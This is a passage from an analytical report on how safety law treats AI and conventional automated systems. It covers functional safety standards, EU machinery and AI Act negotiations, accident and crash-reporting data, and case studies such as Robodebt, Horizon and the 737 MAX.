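The main technical standard for such systems is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first issued in the late 1990s and revised in 2010. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on an automatic system responding correctly when needed. Inspectors commonly treat IEC 61508, or its version for process plants, IEC 61511, as a benchmark for good practice, although the standard is not a law.

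Designers start with the accident they want to prevent. Suppose the reactor would overheat dangerously once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Each overheating is a "demand" on the shutdown system. Suppose the company can tolerate 0.00005 explosions a year, or one in 20,000 years. An explosion happens only if there is a demand and the shutdown fails, so the probability of failure per demand can be at most 0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

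IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The last column shows what each level would mean for this reactor.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Explosions, with one demand every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | One in 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | One in 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | One in 10,000 to 100,000 years |
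| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | One in 100,000 to 1,000,000 years |

The reactor's shutdown system needs SIL 3. If an independent relief valve would prevent nine out of ten explosions, the shutdown system could fail ten times as often, and SIL 2 would be enough. If the plant were next to a town and the company could tolerate only a tenth as many explosions, the system would need SIL 4. Higher levels have stricter requirements for design, testing and the independence of the people who check the work.

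Engineers calculate a figure like 0.0005 from component failure rates and how often staff test the system, because nobody can confirm it by waiting for failures. Suppose a simple system develops a hidden fault once in 1,000 years on average, and staff test it every year. A fault then lasts about half a year on average before a test reveals it, so the system is out of action for 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 of the time, exactly the limit. If staff tested it only every two years, the figure would double to 0.001 and the system would no longer qualify for SIL 3. This calculation works for parts that wear out, but software doesn't wear out, so the standard controls software errors through how engineers specify, write and check the code.

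The method depends heavily on estimates. If the company claimed that the reactor would overheat only once in a hundred years, the same plant would need SIL 2 instead of SIL 3. New York employers can similarly escape the city's hiring law by adjusting the weight they give to a software score. But an inspector can ask to see the plant's temperature records, which may show that an estimate is too optimistic.

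### AI in functional safety standards

IEC 61508 includes AI fault correction in a table of software techniques. The table is neutral on the technique at safety integrity level (SIL) 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, though a designer can still use it after justifying it to the assessor. The entry covers only this narrow use of AI and predates modern machine learning.

The greater obstacle to using a trained model, whatever it is called, is the difficulty of specifying and verifying its behavior. IEC 61508 calls for engineers to write down what the software must do and then show that the code does it. They can do this for a rule that acts at 110°C, but nobody can write down what every person looks like to a camera. Engineers can instead test the model, but to be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands, they need about 6,000 consecutive tests without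 a failure. The test conditions also have to match those in the plant, because a model that passed in good light might still fail in steam or fog.

In 2024 the standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on the problem, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It classifies an AI component partly by whether engineers can check it with existing methods, need additional ones, or have no adequate methods. It also considers how the component is used, because a model that makes safety decisions needs much more evidence of safety than one that cannot affect them. For example, a company could let a trained model run the reactor and keep a hand-written shutdown system to stop the process if it leaves safe limits. The model could then make mistakes without causing an explosion, and the strictest checks would apply to the shutdown system, which is a few lines of simple code.

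The technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements, so ISO and IEC have been preparing a series of specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set them. Their approach gives some support to people who want special rules for trained systems, because it adds checks on the grounds that such systems are hard to verify.

### Seveso III and the quantity of chemicals

In 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin. The European Community adopted its first directive on major industrial accidents in 1982, and the current version, Seveso III, dates from 2012. It applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of dangerous substances. For chlorine, the basic duties start at 10 tonnes and the stricter ones at 25. For anhydrous ammonia, the thresholds are 50 and 200 tonnes.

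A site with several toxic substances has to divide the amount of each by its threshold and add the results. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of ammonia is below both basic thresholds, but its total is 6/10 + 30/50 = 1.2. The directive applies because the total is at least 1.

The operator of such a site must notify the authorities and have a written policy for preventing major accidents. If the site exceeds the higher thresholds, the operator must also produce a safety report and emergency plans. The safety report must describe the equipment that keeps the plant safe, including the shutdown system, whether that system relies on a trained model, a hand-written program or electrical relays with no software.

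The quantity of a substance on site is a crude measure of danger. A plant with 9 tonnes of chlorine may fall outside the Seveso III directive, even though a leak could kill many people. But firms usually avoid the directive by storing less, which makes the site less dangerous, even if more frequent deliveries move some of the risk to the roads. By contrast, a firm that avoids the AI Act by replacing a trained model with hand-set rules may not reduce the danger.

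American rules work in a similar way. OSHA has no standard specific to robots, but it has had one for process safety since 1992. That standard applies, for example, to a plant with 1,500 pounds of chlorine.

The Seveso accident clearly helped put major hazards on the agenda, which fits the explanation that disasters lead to scrutiny. But the resulting law covers sites based on what they could release, including thousands that have never had a serious accident.

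### Two controllers for the same gas valve

By contrast, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

Suppose an automatic valve protects the pipe at a gas company's pressure-reducing station. One controller closes the valve when the pressure reaches 5 bar. Another uses a model trained on years of data to predict a surge, and closes the valve a few seconds earlier. The trained controller would be a high-risk system under the Act, because it infers and its purpose is safety in the gas supply. The Act would not cover the hand-written controller, although the same pipe would burst if it failed.

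Other laws still apply to the hand-written controller. EU rules on pressure equipment generally require an outside body to check such safety devices before sale. National gas safety and workplace laws also apply, and the EU has laws on the resilience and cybersecurity of essential services. The exclusion from the AI Act therefore leaves a serious gap only where sector law is weak.

The Act's list of infrastructure omits chemical production, so a trained shutdown system in a chlorine plant could not be high-risk by this route, although a trained controller for a village's water pressure could. The shutdown system might still qualify as a safety component of pressure equipment, because the Act also treats some parts of regulated products as high-risk. Until July 2026, the Act's main duties were due to apply to machinery in the same way.

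### The 2023 Machinery Regulation

EU machinery law covers products from circular saws to humanoid robots. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. For the six categories in Part A of the regulation's list, an outside testing organisation called a notified body must always do the assessment. For the 19 categories in Part B, manufacturers may do it themselves only if they fully follow official standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

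Part A includes vehicle lifts, certain tools that fire cartridges, safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. Part B includes ordinary logic units for safety functions, along with circular saws and metal presses. Hand-written safety logic therefore gets scrutiny too, but its maker can avoid the outside check by following the standards.

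IndustriAll Europe, a federation of mining, manufacturing and energy unions, complains that lawmakers cut the categories needing an outside check from 25 to six while negotiating the regulation. The change is less drastic than it sounds because the other 19 are still in Part B, but it lets more manufacturers assess their own products.

The European Commission can add a category to the list only if it finds a serious potential risk, based on the probability and severity of harm. Part A requires another reason as well, such as repeated accidents, a lack of suitable standards, or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology. Novelty can therefore make the rules stricter, but only for machines that already pose a serious potential risk.

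Accident data are probably too poor to have determined how the rules classify self-learning systems. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe a study that had to use inconsistent national records. Participants at the meeting wanted the study to establish whether the machine was at fault in each accident, which the raw counts don't show.

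The Machinery Regulation also has special design rules for self-evolving machines that can operate autonomously. These machines must stay within their defined task and area of movement, and it must always be possible to correct them. Their safety software must record data on its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Where relevant, they must also respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions, and communicate what they will do and why.

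This last rule treats human-like communication as a way to make a machine safer. Whether Part A covers a humanoid such as Digit depends on whether machine learning performs one of its safety functions, not on its arms and legs.

### What counts as "self-evolving"?

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, which gives the position of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes a hypothetical forklift that uses AI to detect people and brake. When a colleague steps out from behind boxes, the system fails to recognise him and the driver has to brake. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

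Whether such a system needs an outside check depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". A model that continues to learn in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but most manufacturers would probably prefer to train and test a model, then freeze it before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that a frozen model still counts because its behaviour evolved during training and remains hard to predict. Intertek would gain business from this reading. "Evolving" ordinarily suggests a system that keeps changing, but Intertek is right that a frozen model can be just as unpredictable in new situations.

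The wording also affects the AI duties. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), an AI safety component in a machine is high-risk only if the machine or component is on the Machinery Regulation's list. The British government wrote the memorandum because EU machinery law applies in Northern Ireland. Being in Part B of the list is enough to qualify, even if the manufacturer follows the standards and avoids an outside check. The table applies these rules to an ordinary forklift, which isn't on the list itself.

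| Braking system | Outside check? | High-risk AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, built in by the forklift's maker | No | No |
| Trained and still learning, built in | Always | Yes |
| Trained and then fixed, built in | Disputed | Disputed |
| Hand-written person detector, sold separately | Unless the maker fully follows the standards | No |
| Trained and then fixed person detector, sold separately | At least unless the maker fully follows the standards | Yes |

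If a fixed model doesn't count as self-evolving, the forklift's maker could avoid the high-risk duties by building the detector itself instead of buying one, even though the detector would be no less likely to miss someone. The Commission's expert group is working on a guide to the regulation that covers AI, but it won't be binding.

### The 2026 negotiations

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two sections, A and B. For products under Section A, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, in addition to the product law. For products under Section B, which include cars and aircraft, lawmakers instead write corresponding duties into the product law. Machinery was originally in Section A, and the dispute was over whether to move it to Section B.

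The Commission's first proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to the AI Act, did not include changes to the Machinery Regulation. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted to move all the product laws in Section A to Section B. The machinery amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation.

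Industry associations had lobbied for the move. *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, says the goal is a single assessment with the same level of protection. Without the move, manufacturers would have to meet overlapping requirements under two laws, although official standards for AI were largely missing and too few notified bodies were approved to assess it. But ZVEI also welcomes the prospect that manufacturers could assess their own products again, which could reduce scrutiny in practice even if the written requirements stayed the same.

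The cost estimates vary widely. According to ZVEI, the Commission puts the extra cost of one high-risk product at up to €319,000, or between €23,850 and €40,400 if a firm can reuse its existing procedures. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, claims that the move saves a typical smaller manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. ZVEI also cites a total cost of €30 billion over five years for the old system, which would require about 94,000 high-risk products even at €319,000 each. The estimate presumably covers all the industries in Section A, but it still looks high given the British government's view that relatively few machines currently qualify as high-risk. If that view is right, the unions were also fighting over protections that would affect few machines at first, though more are likely to qualify later.

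VDMA, which represents German machine builders, wanted to keep the old text if lawmakers could agree only on a halfway solution. It also wanted the definition of "safety component" to exclude components a product needs to function. A trained controller that both moves a robot arm and keeps it away from people might then have been exempt from the high-risk duties, because the arm can't work without it.

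The German government supported the manufacturers. At the Hannover industrial fair on 19 April, Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to try to exempt industrial AI from the EU's "regulatory straightjacket" (Rinke and Burger, 2026, *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*). He cited productivity, efficiency and lower costs, but did not argue that industrial machines were safer than consumer products.

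Other governments resisted, and on 23 April the member states rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). Talks with Parliament broke down later that month. A journalist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* identified the move to Section B as the point of conflict.

The unions opposed the change. Before the deal, industriAll Europe asked for a binding guarantee that the change wouldn't reduce protection, an assessment of how it would affect workers' safety, and evidence that the existing rules were too burdensome. The ETUC argued that the AI Act already let firms combine its procedures with those of product law. ZVEI replied that combining the procedures would still leave manufacturers with overlapping requirements.

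Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the negotiators reached a compromise on 7 May. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices and the other products in Section A. It requires the Commission to add high-risk AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law that the Commission adopts and Parliament or the member states can block. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

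Lawmakers did not adopt VDMA's narrower definition. A component still counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to the explanatory text, a function that only provides convenience, automation or better performance is not a safety function. Emergency braking on a forklift clearly meets the definition, so the open question is whether the system is on the machinery list.

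### Why medical devices stayed in Section A

Risk doesn't easily explain why medical devices were treated differently from machinery. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, and DIGITALEUROPE complained that the final deal left them out. The new regulation justifies moving machinery by citing the "specific nature" of the sector, but doesn't explain why machinery suits Section B better than medical devices do.

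The industry's argument was arguably stronger for medical devices than for machinery. ZVEI and Ebers both criticise the fact that medical device law weighs benefits against risks while the AI Act doesn't. A surgeon may reasonably accept a risk from a device that saves lives, but a factory has less reason to accept one from a machine that packs boxes. The two laws also define a substantial change to a product differently.

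The EU had one good reason to treat machinery differently. It had just rewritten machinery law with machine learning in mind, while the main regulation on medical devices dates from 2017 and has rules on software but none specifically on self-learning systems. Bargaining probably mattered more. Parliament wanted to move every product, the member states wanted to move none, and Germany pushed hard for its manufacturers, which resulted in a concession on machinery alone.

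By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it can limit the AI Act's duties for medical devices and other Section A products because their own laws already give equal or better protection. Manufacturers could then avoid duplicate work while remaining subject to the AI Act.

### Did the move reduce scrutiny?

The AI Act's duties for AI in products had not started to apply, and the new regulation postponed them for every industry from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Trade Union Confederation objects to a "two-year limbo" without AI safeguards for machinery, but workers would have had to wait just as long for these duties if machinery had stayed in Section A of the Act's Annex I. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving systems will still apply from January 2027.

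Under Section A, the duties would have started automatically in August 2028, but under Section B there will be no duties to apply until the Commission adopts its delegated act. Delay is a concern because the Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk AI in May 2026, three months after the legal deadline. Parliament and the member states normally have two months to object to a delegated act on machinery and can extend this to four, so the Commission should adopt the act by early April 2028 to leave time for the longer period before August.

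The content of the Commission's act matters more than its date. The new regulation requires the act to ensure that the relevant AI Act requirements "are reflected" and that the level of protection is "consistent". In its memorandum, the British government says it expects the Commission to leave out requirements that machinery law already covers. This could sensibly avoid duplication or be an excuse for weaker rules, depending on how closely the existing provisions match those in the AI Act. The table compares the main provisions.

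| Subject | Machinery Regulation now | What the delegated act would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No rule on its quality | Checks that the data represent the people and conditions the machine will meet |
| Records | Data on safety decisions kept for a year, only to prove conformity to authorities | Enough detail to trace why a system failed |
| Accuracy | Errors in the control logic must not create hazards | A way to measure and report how often a model fails |
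| Human oversight | It must always be possible to correct a self-evolving machine | Rules on who can override it, and when |
| Use after sale | No AI-specific monitoring | A plan to monitor performance and report serious incidents quickly |

The data requirement would mean checking that the forklift's model can recognise someone who is crouching, carrying a large box or using a wheelchair. Good records would let investigators tell a sensor failure from a model failure.

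The rules on human oversight show why a sector law may suit machinery better. The AI Act refers to a person's ability to override or reverse a system's output where appropriate. That ability is plainly desirable for a system that recommends job applicants, but an operator who can reverse an emergency stop may get someone killed. The Machinery Regulation forbids anything that prevents a machine from stopping once it has received the command. A delegated act could reconcile the two laws by letting people trigger a stop at any time but not cancel one.

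Some worker protections may be lost in the move. Under Section A, employers would have had to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, and to assign competent people to oversee it. The delegated act doesn't have to reflect these duties. They also don't fit well into the part of the Machinery Regulation that the act will amend, which covers how manufacturers design and build machines. EU workplace law already requires employers to consult workers about the safety effects of new technology, whatever it is called, but it lacks the same specific duties for AI.

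Penalties could also be weaker under the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act ties its maximum fines to worldwide turnover, while the Machinery Regulation lets each member state set its own penalties, and a country with many machine builders might set lower ones.

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for stricter control of automated decisions, objects more broadly in *The AI Omnibus* that machinery law deals with physical safety and was not designed for all the harms AI can cause, such as effects on work pace and task allocation. The concern is fair, but other rules partly cover it. The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor workers' performance or allocate tasks based on their behaviour, and moving machinery to Section B doesn't remove them from that list. The Machinery Regulation also directs designers to avoid making people work at a pace set by the machine.

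Under the current text, the move mostly transfers scrutiny of the manufacturer to a sector law, but it reduces the employer's duties and makes the rest depend on the Commission. The Commission's new power lets it add safety requirements, however strict, but not decide which machines they cover. Those requirements will apply to a built-in model only if the machinery list covers it. To protect the colleague behind the boxes from a model fixed before sale, the Commission would have to either interpret "self-evolving" broadly, which a court might reject, or use its separate power to amend the list.

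## Accident counts, news coverage and cases of harm

This section examines whether the automated systems that hurt the most people get the most scrutiny. This can be tested with death counts for workplace robots and, less well, for driverless cars. Nobody keeps a comparable count for software that harms people through debt notices and prosecutions, so the evidence there comes from a few well-documented scandals.

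### Robots and other machines at work

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne works at NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. He searched official descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each match to check that a robot was involved.

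Most of these robots were fixed factory machines that looked nothing like people. In 32 cases a robot moving under its own power hit the worker, and at least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. Layne thinks the best way to prevent deaths from fixed robots is to keep people out of the robot's enclosure and cut its power before any repair. OSHA's rules on guards and power already require this for machines of all kinds.

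Other machines kill far more people than robots do. *Trends of Occupational Fatalities Involving Machines, United States, 1992–2010* (Marsh and Fosbroke, 2015) counted 14,625 deaths over 19 years, or about 770 a year. Tractors accounted for 4,279 of them and forklifts for 1,487. Layne's figures imply between 25 and 32 robot deaths in the same years, about one for every 500 machine deaths. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 21 workers died in riding lawn mower accidents in 2014, roughly as many as died in robot accidents in 13 years.

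These totals don't show that a robot is safer than a lawn mower, because far fewer people work near robots. Suppose one person a year dies among 50,000 who work beside robots, and 60 die among 6 million who work beside other machines. Fewer people would die beside robots, but the death rate there would be twice as high, at 2 per 100,000 workers compared with 1. A fair comparison needs a measure of exposure, such as the hours people spend within a machine's reach.

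Nobody has a death rate for people who work near robots. Marsh and Fosbroke give a rate of 0.6 machine deaths a year per 100,000 full-time workers, but they count all workers, including those who never go near a machine. Limiting the comparison to manufacturing helps a little. Manufacturing had about 97 machine deaths a year between 2003 and 2010, and Layne found about 1.2 robot deaths a year in manufacturing over his whole study period. That is about one robot death for every 80 machine deaths, compared with one for every 500 across all industries. Layne also notes that yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017, while American robot deaths stayed roughly level. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell, though worldwide installations are a poor guide to how many Americans worked near robots.

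The accident count depends on how investigators label the machine. The official codes for causes of injury had no separate category for robots, so Layne had to search written descriptions of accidents for particular words, and 36 of the 41 he found contained "robot". If an investigator wrote "automatic press", the search would probably have missed the accident. Layne thinks his total is too low. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than Layne's total over a shorter period. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* says the missing codes make it hard to tell how often such accidents happen.

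OSHA's rules don't cover self-employed workers, regardless of what their machines are called. These workers accounted for a third of the deaths that Marsh and Fosbroke counted, and their death rate was about four times that of other workers. A self-employed farmer on an old tractor with no roll bar is in much more danger than most factory workers, but he has no employer for OSHA to inspect.

### News stories per accident

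No published study appears to compare news coverage per accident for robots, driverless cars or AI with that for ordinary machines. The claim that robots get too much press therefore rests on anecdotes, though some are striking.

In June 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany crushed a 22-year-old contractor who was helping to install it. A tweet by Sarah O'Connor, a *Financial Times* reporter, helped spread the story around the world, and hundreds of people replied with jokes about Sarah Connor, the heroine of the *Terminator* films. A fatal accident with a conveyor belt would probably not have drawn the same response. The robot was an industrial arm with no human features, so the response must have come mostly from the word "robot" and the films people associate with it.

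An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in March 2018, and newspapers on several continents reported it. About 6,300 pedestrians died on American roads that year, and few of those deaths made national news. Herzberg's death was widely reported as the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian, and that novelty explains the coverage at least as well as human likeness does.

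A proper study would start from accident records instead of news archives, because archives contain only the accidents that reporters covered. Researchers could take every fatal machine accident over ten years, count the news stories about each, and compare the counts for robots and other machines, controlling for the number of victims, the place and the year.

### What carmakers must report

American car regulation separates systems by how much of the driving they do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) orders companies to report certain crashes if one of these systems was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, sets different reporting duties for driver assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises, and for automated driving systems, which start at level 3 of the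 SAE scale.

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (level 2) | Automated driving (levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, nothing worse | No report | Report within five days |
| Damage over $1,000, nothing worse | No report | Report by the middle of the next month |
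| Smaller damage | No report | Monthly report in some cases, such as when no other vehicle was involved |

If a supervised car and a driverless car each hit a wall and are towed away, but nobody is hurt and no airbags deploy, only the driverless car's company has to report the crash. Applying the stricter rule to the more autonomous car makes some sense, since it may have nobody inside to report a crash. The car's name doesn't affect which rule applies. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" counts as driver assistance because a person must watch the road.

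A system's level of autonomy is a poor measure of the harm it does, because supervised systems are in many more cars and also kill people. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, driver-assistance software from the small firm comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11 others (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The lighter reporting requirements for supervised systems still cover crashes this serious, but they leave out many minor ones that might have given an early warning.

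The categories also cause errors in the data. NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the order, companies had reported driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa. Consumer Reports, a consumer research group, welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version no longer requires some reports and does little about companies that fail to file required reports.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

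Waymo's driverless taxis had driven more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer, than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. That implies roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries, Waymo calculates that there were 95 percent fewer, or 55 fewer, which implies about three instead of 58.

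Waymo compiled these figures itself, but outside evidence mostly supports them. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, the rate was higher than for human drivers. Another limit is that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's record also provides little evidence about deaths, since average American drivers would cause only about three in 270 million miles.

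In November 2026 California banned Waymo's autonomous cars from its freeways. On 5 November three of them drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A widely shared video showed another trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective measures (quoted in Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

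The ban and the injury figures concern different things, so the figures don't show that the ban was panic about robots. A road crew can't tell from an average over 270 million miles, much of it on city streets, whether the next car will stop at the cones. The ban was also narrow. The cars kept running in cities, and the department was responding to a recurring fault. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California in 2026, and that the company paused them in its other markets too.

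The same software drives every Waymo car, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them. Restricting the fleet is therefore closer to suspending one bad driver, though a critic could call it a double standard because California doesn't ban all human drivers when three of them ignore a closure. The same reasoning supports what NHTSA's head did in July 2026, when he responded to a "clear pattern" by demanding that self-driving companies stop their cars from interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026)).

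The federal order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a car that drives into a closure and hits nothing doesn't trigger a crash report. A regulator relying only on those reports would have missed the incidents behind the ban. The video may have made the department act sooner, though the department gave the construction zones as its reason.

### The campaign against "killer robots"

The survey experiments on autonomous weapons found that the phrase "killer robots" barely changed public opinion, but it may still have changed how much attention the subject got. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed key events of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to study how science fiction influences real policy. She had earlier written on Duck of Minerva that she thought the name helped with the media, based on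 conversations with people in the movement.

Interviews are a good way to learn why campaigners chose a name, but they can't be used to count the articles written because of it. Carpenter's post gives no figures for coverage before and after the name came into use, or for a similar campaign with a less striking name. One reader of the post feared that a comic-book name would instead make a serious subject easy to dismiss.

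Weapons that can fire without a person's approval existed long before the campaign began in 2013. Since 1980 the US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can automatically detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles, because a sailor might have only seconds to decide. The Patriot air defence system also has an automatic mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A US defence advisory board later found that crews had learned to trust the software in a largely automatic system. The deaths led to military inquiries, but not to an international campaign.

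A 2012 Pentagon directive required senior officials to review new autonomous weapons but exempted supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets. The exemption may be reasonable, since a gun that fires at missiles over open sea is less likely to hit a civilian than a machine that searches a town for fighters. The exempted systems are also ones that armies already own. Either their function or their familiarity could explain the exemption, so it doesn't show that the robot label made the difference.

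Land mines are better evidence, because campaigners won a treaty against anti-personnel mines in 1997 without calling them robots. A mine is one of the crudest autonomous weapons. It explodes when someone steps on it, without anyone deciding whether that person is a soldier or a child. The treaty defines anti-personnel mines by what they do, as mines designed to explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". The campaign could point to thousands of maimed civilians. Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a ban before there were many victims, so they probably needed a vivid name much more.

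### Robodebt

Critics named an Australian welfare program "Robodebt". From 2015, the government compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records to find overpayments. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records gave only a yearly total, so the program divided the total by 26.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The program would spread her A$26,000 evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Unless she could produce old payslips, the agency would treat the difference as real and demand money back. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies themselves, often by contacting employers.

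The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The families of two young men linked their suicides to the debts. A department's own lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way didn't fit the law. From 2017 tribunal members ruled against individual debts, but the government neither appealed nor changed its method, and most of the rulings went unpublished. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

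The government refunded the money and later agreed to pay compensation, including a further A$475 million in 2025. In 2023, a Royal Commission recommended that Australia create a consistent legal framework for "automated decision-making" and a body to audit its use. That term describes the case better than "AI" because the error came from dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

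### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon is an accounting program that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. The self-employed sub-postmasters who ran many of the branches had to make up any shortfall in their accounts, and Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. In one case, a sub-postmaster entered a transfer of £8,000 in cash, the screen froze, and she pressed the key again. The program recorded the transfer four times, which left her accounts wrong by £24,000.

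The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor at once. Courts convicted nearly 1,000 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences based on Horizon's figures. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result, and that about 10,000 were eligible for compensation.

Sub-postmasters complained from the beginning, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else had the problem. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in May 2009. A High Court judge ruled in December 2019 that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, but by the end of 2023 courts had overturned fewer than 100 convictions. In January 2024, millions of people watched a television drama about the sub-postmasters. Within days the government promised a law to quash the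 convictions, and Parliament passed it that May.

A victim's story drew the public's attention to Horizon, and people could be angry about the system without imagining it as a thinking machine. Since 2000, English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Such evidence was very hard for a shopkeeper to produce without access to the program. In 2025 the government asked for views on changing this presumption, which applies to computers in general.

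### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To make the plane handle like older 737s, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If the sensor was wrong and the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

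A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after the captain had counteracted MCAS more than 20 times. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people in total. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether it was safe to depend on a single sensor. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the unrepaired aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime, but it let them keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded them three days after the second crash.

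The repaired MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and can't overpower the pilots. Congress also changed the law on aircraft certification in December 2020, and manufacturers must now tell the regulator about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. Because this rule is based on a system's function and autonomy, it covers a hand-written program like MCAS, which the EU's definition of an AI system would probably exclude.

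### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A learned model caused only part of the harm in the Dutch case. From 2013 the tax authority used it to score childcare benefit claims by risk of error, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International criticised this in 2021 as ethnic profiling, and the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

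Officials used the model only to select whom to examine. The punishment came from a strict reading of the law, which required parents who couldn't prove they had paid a small contribution to return the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Some of the first known victims were identified without the model, when a fraud team suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to several hundred families who used it. With a lenient repayment rule, the same model would have caused delay and insult but few bankruptcies.

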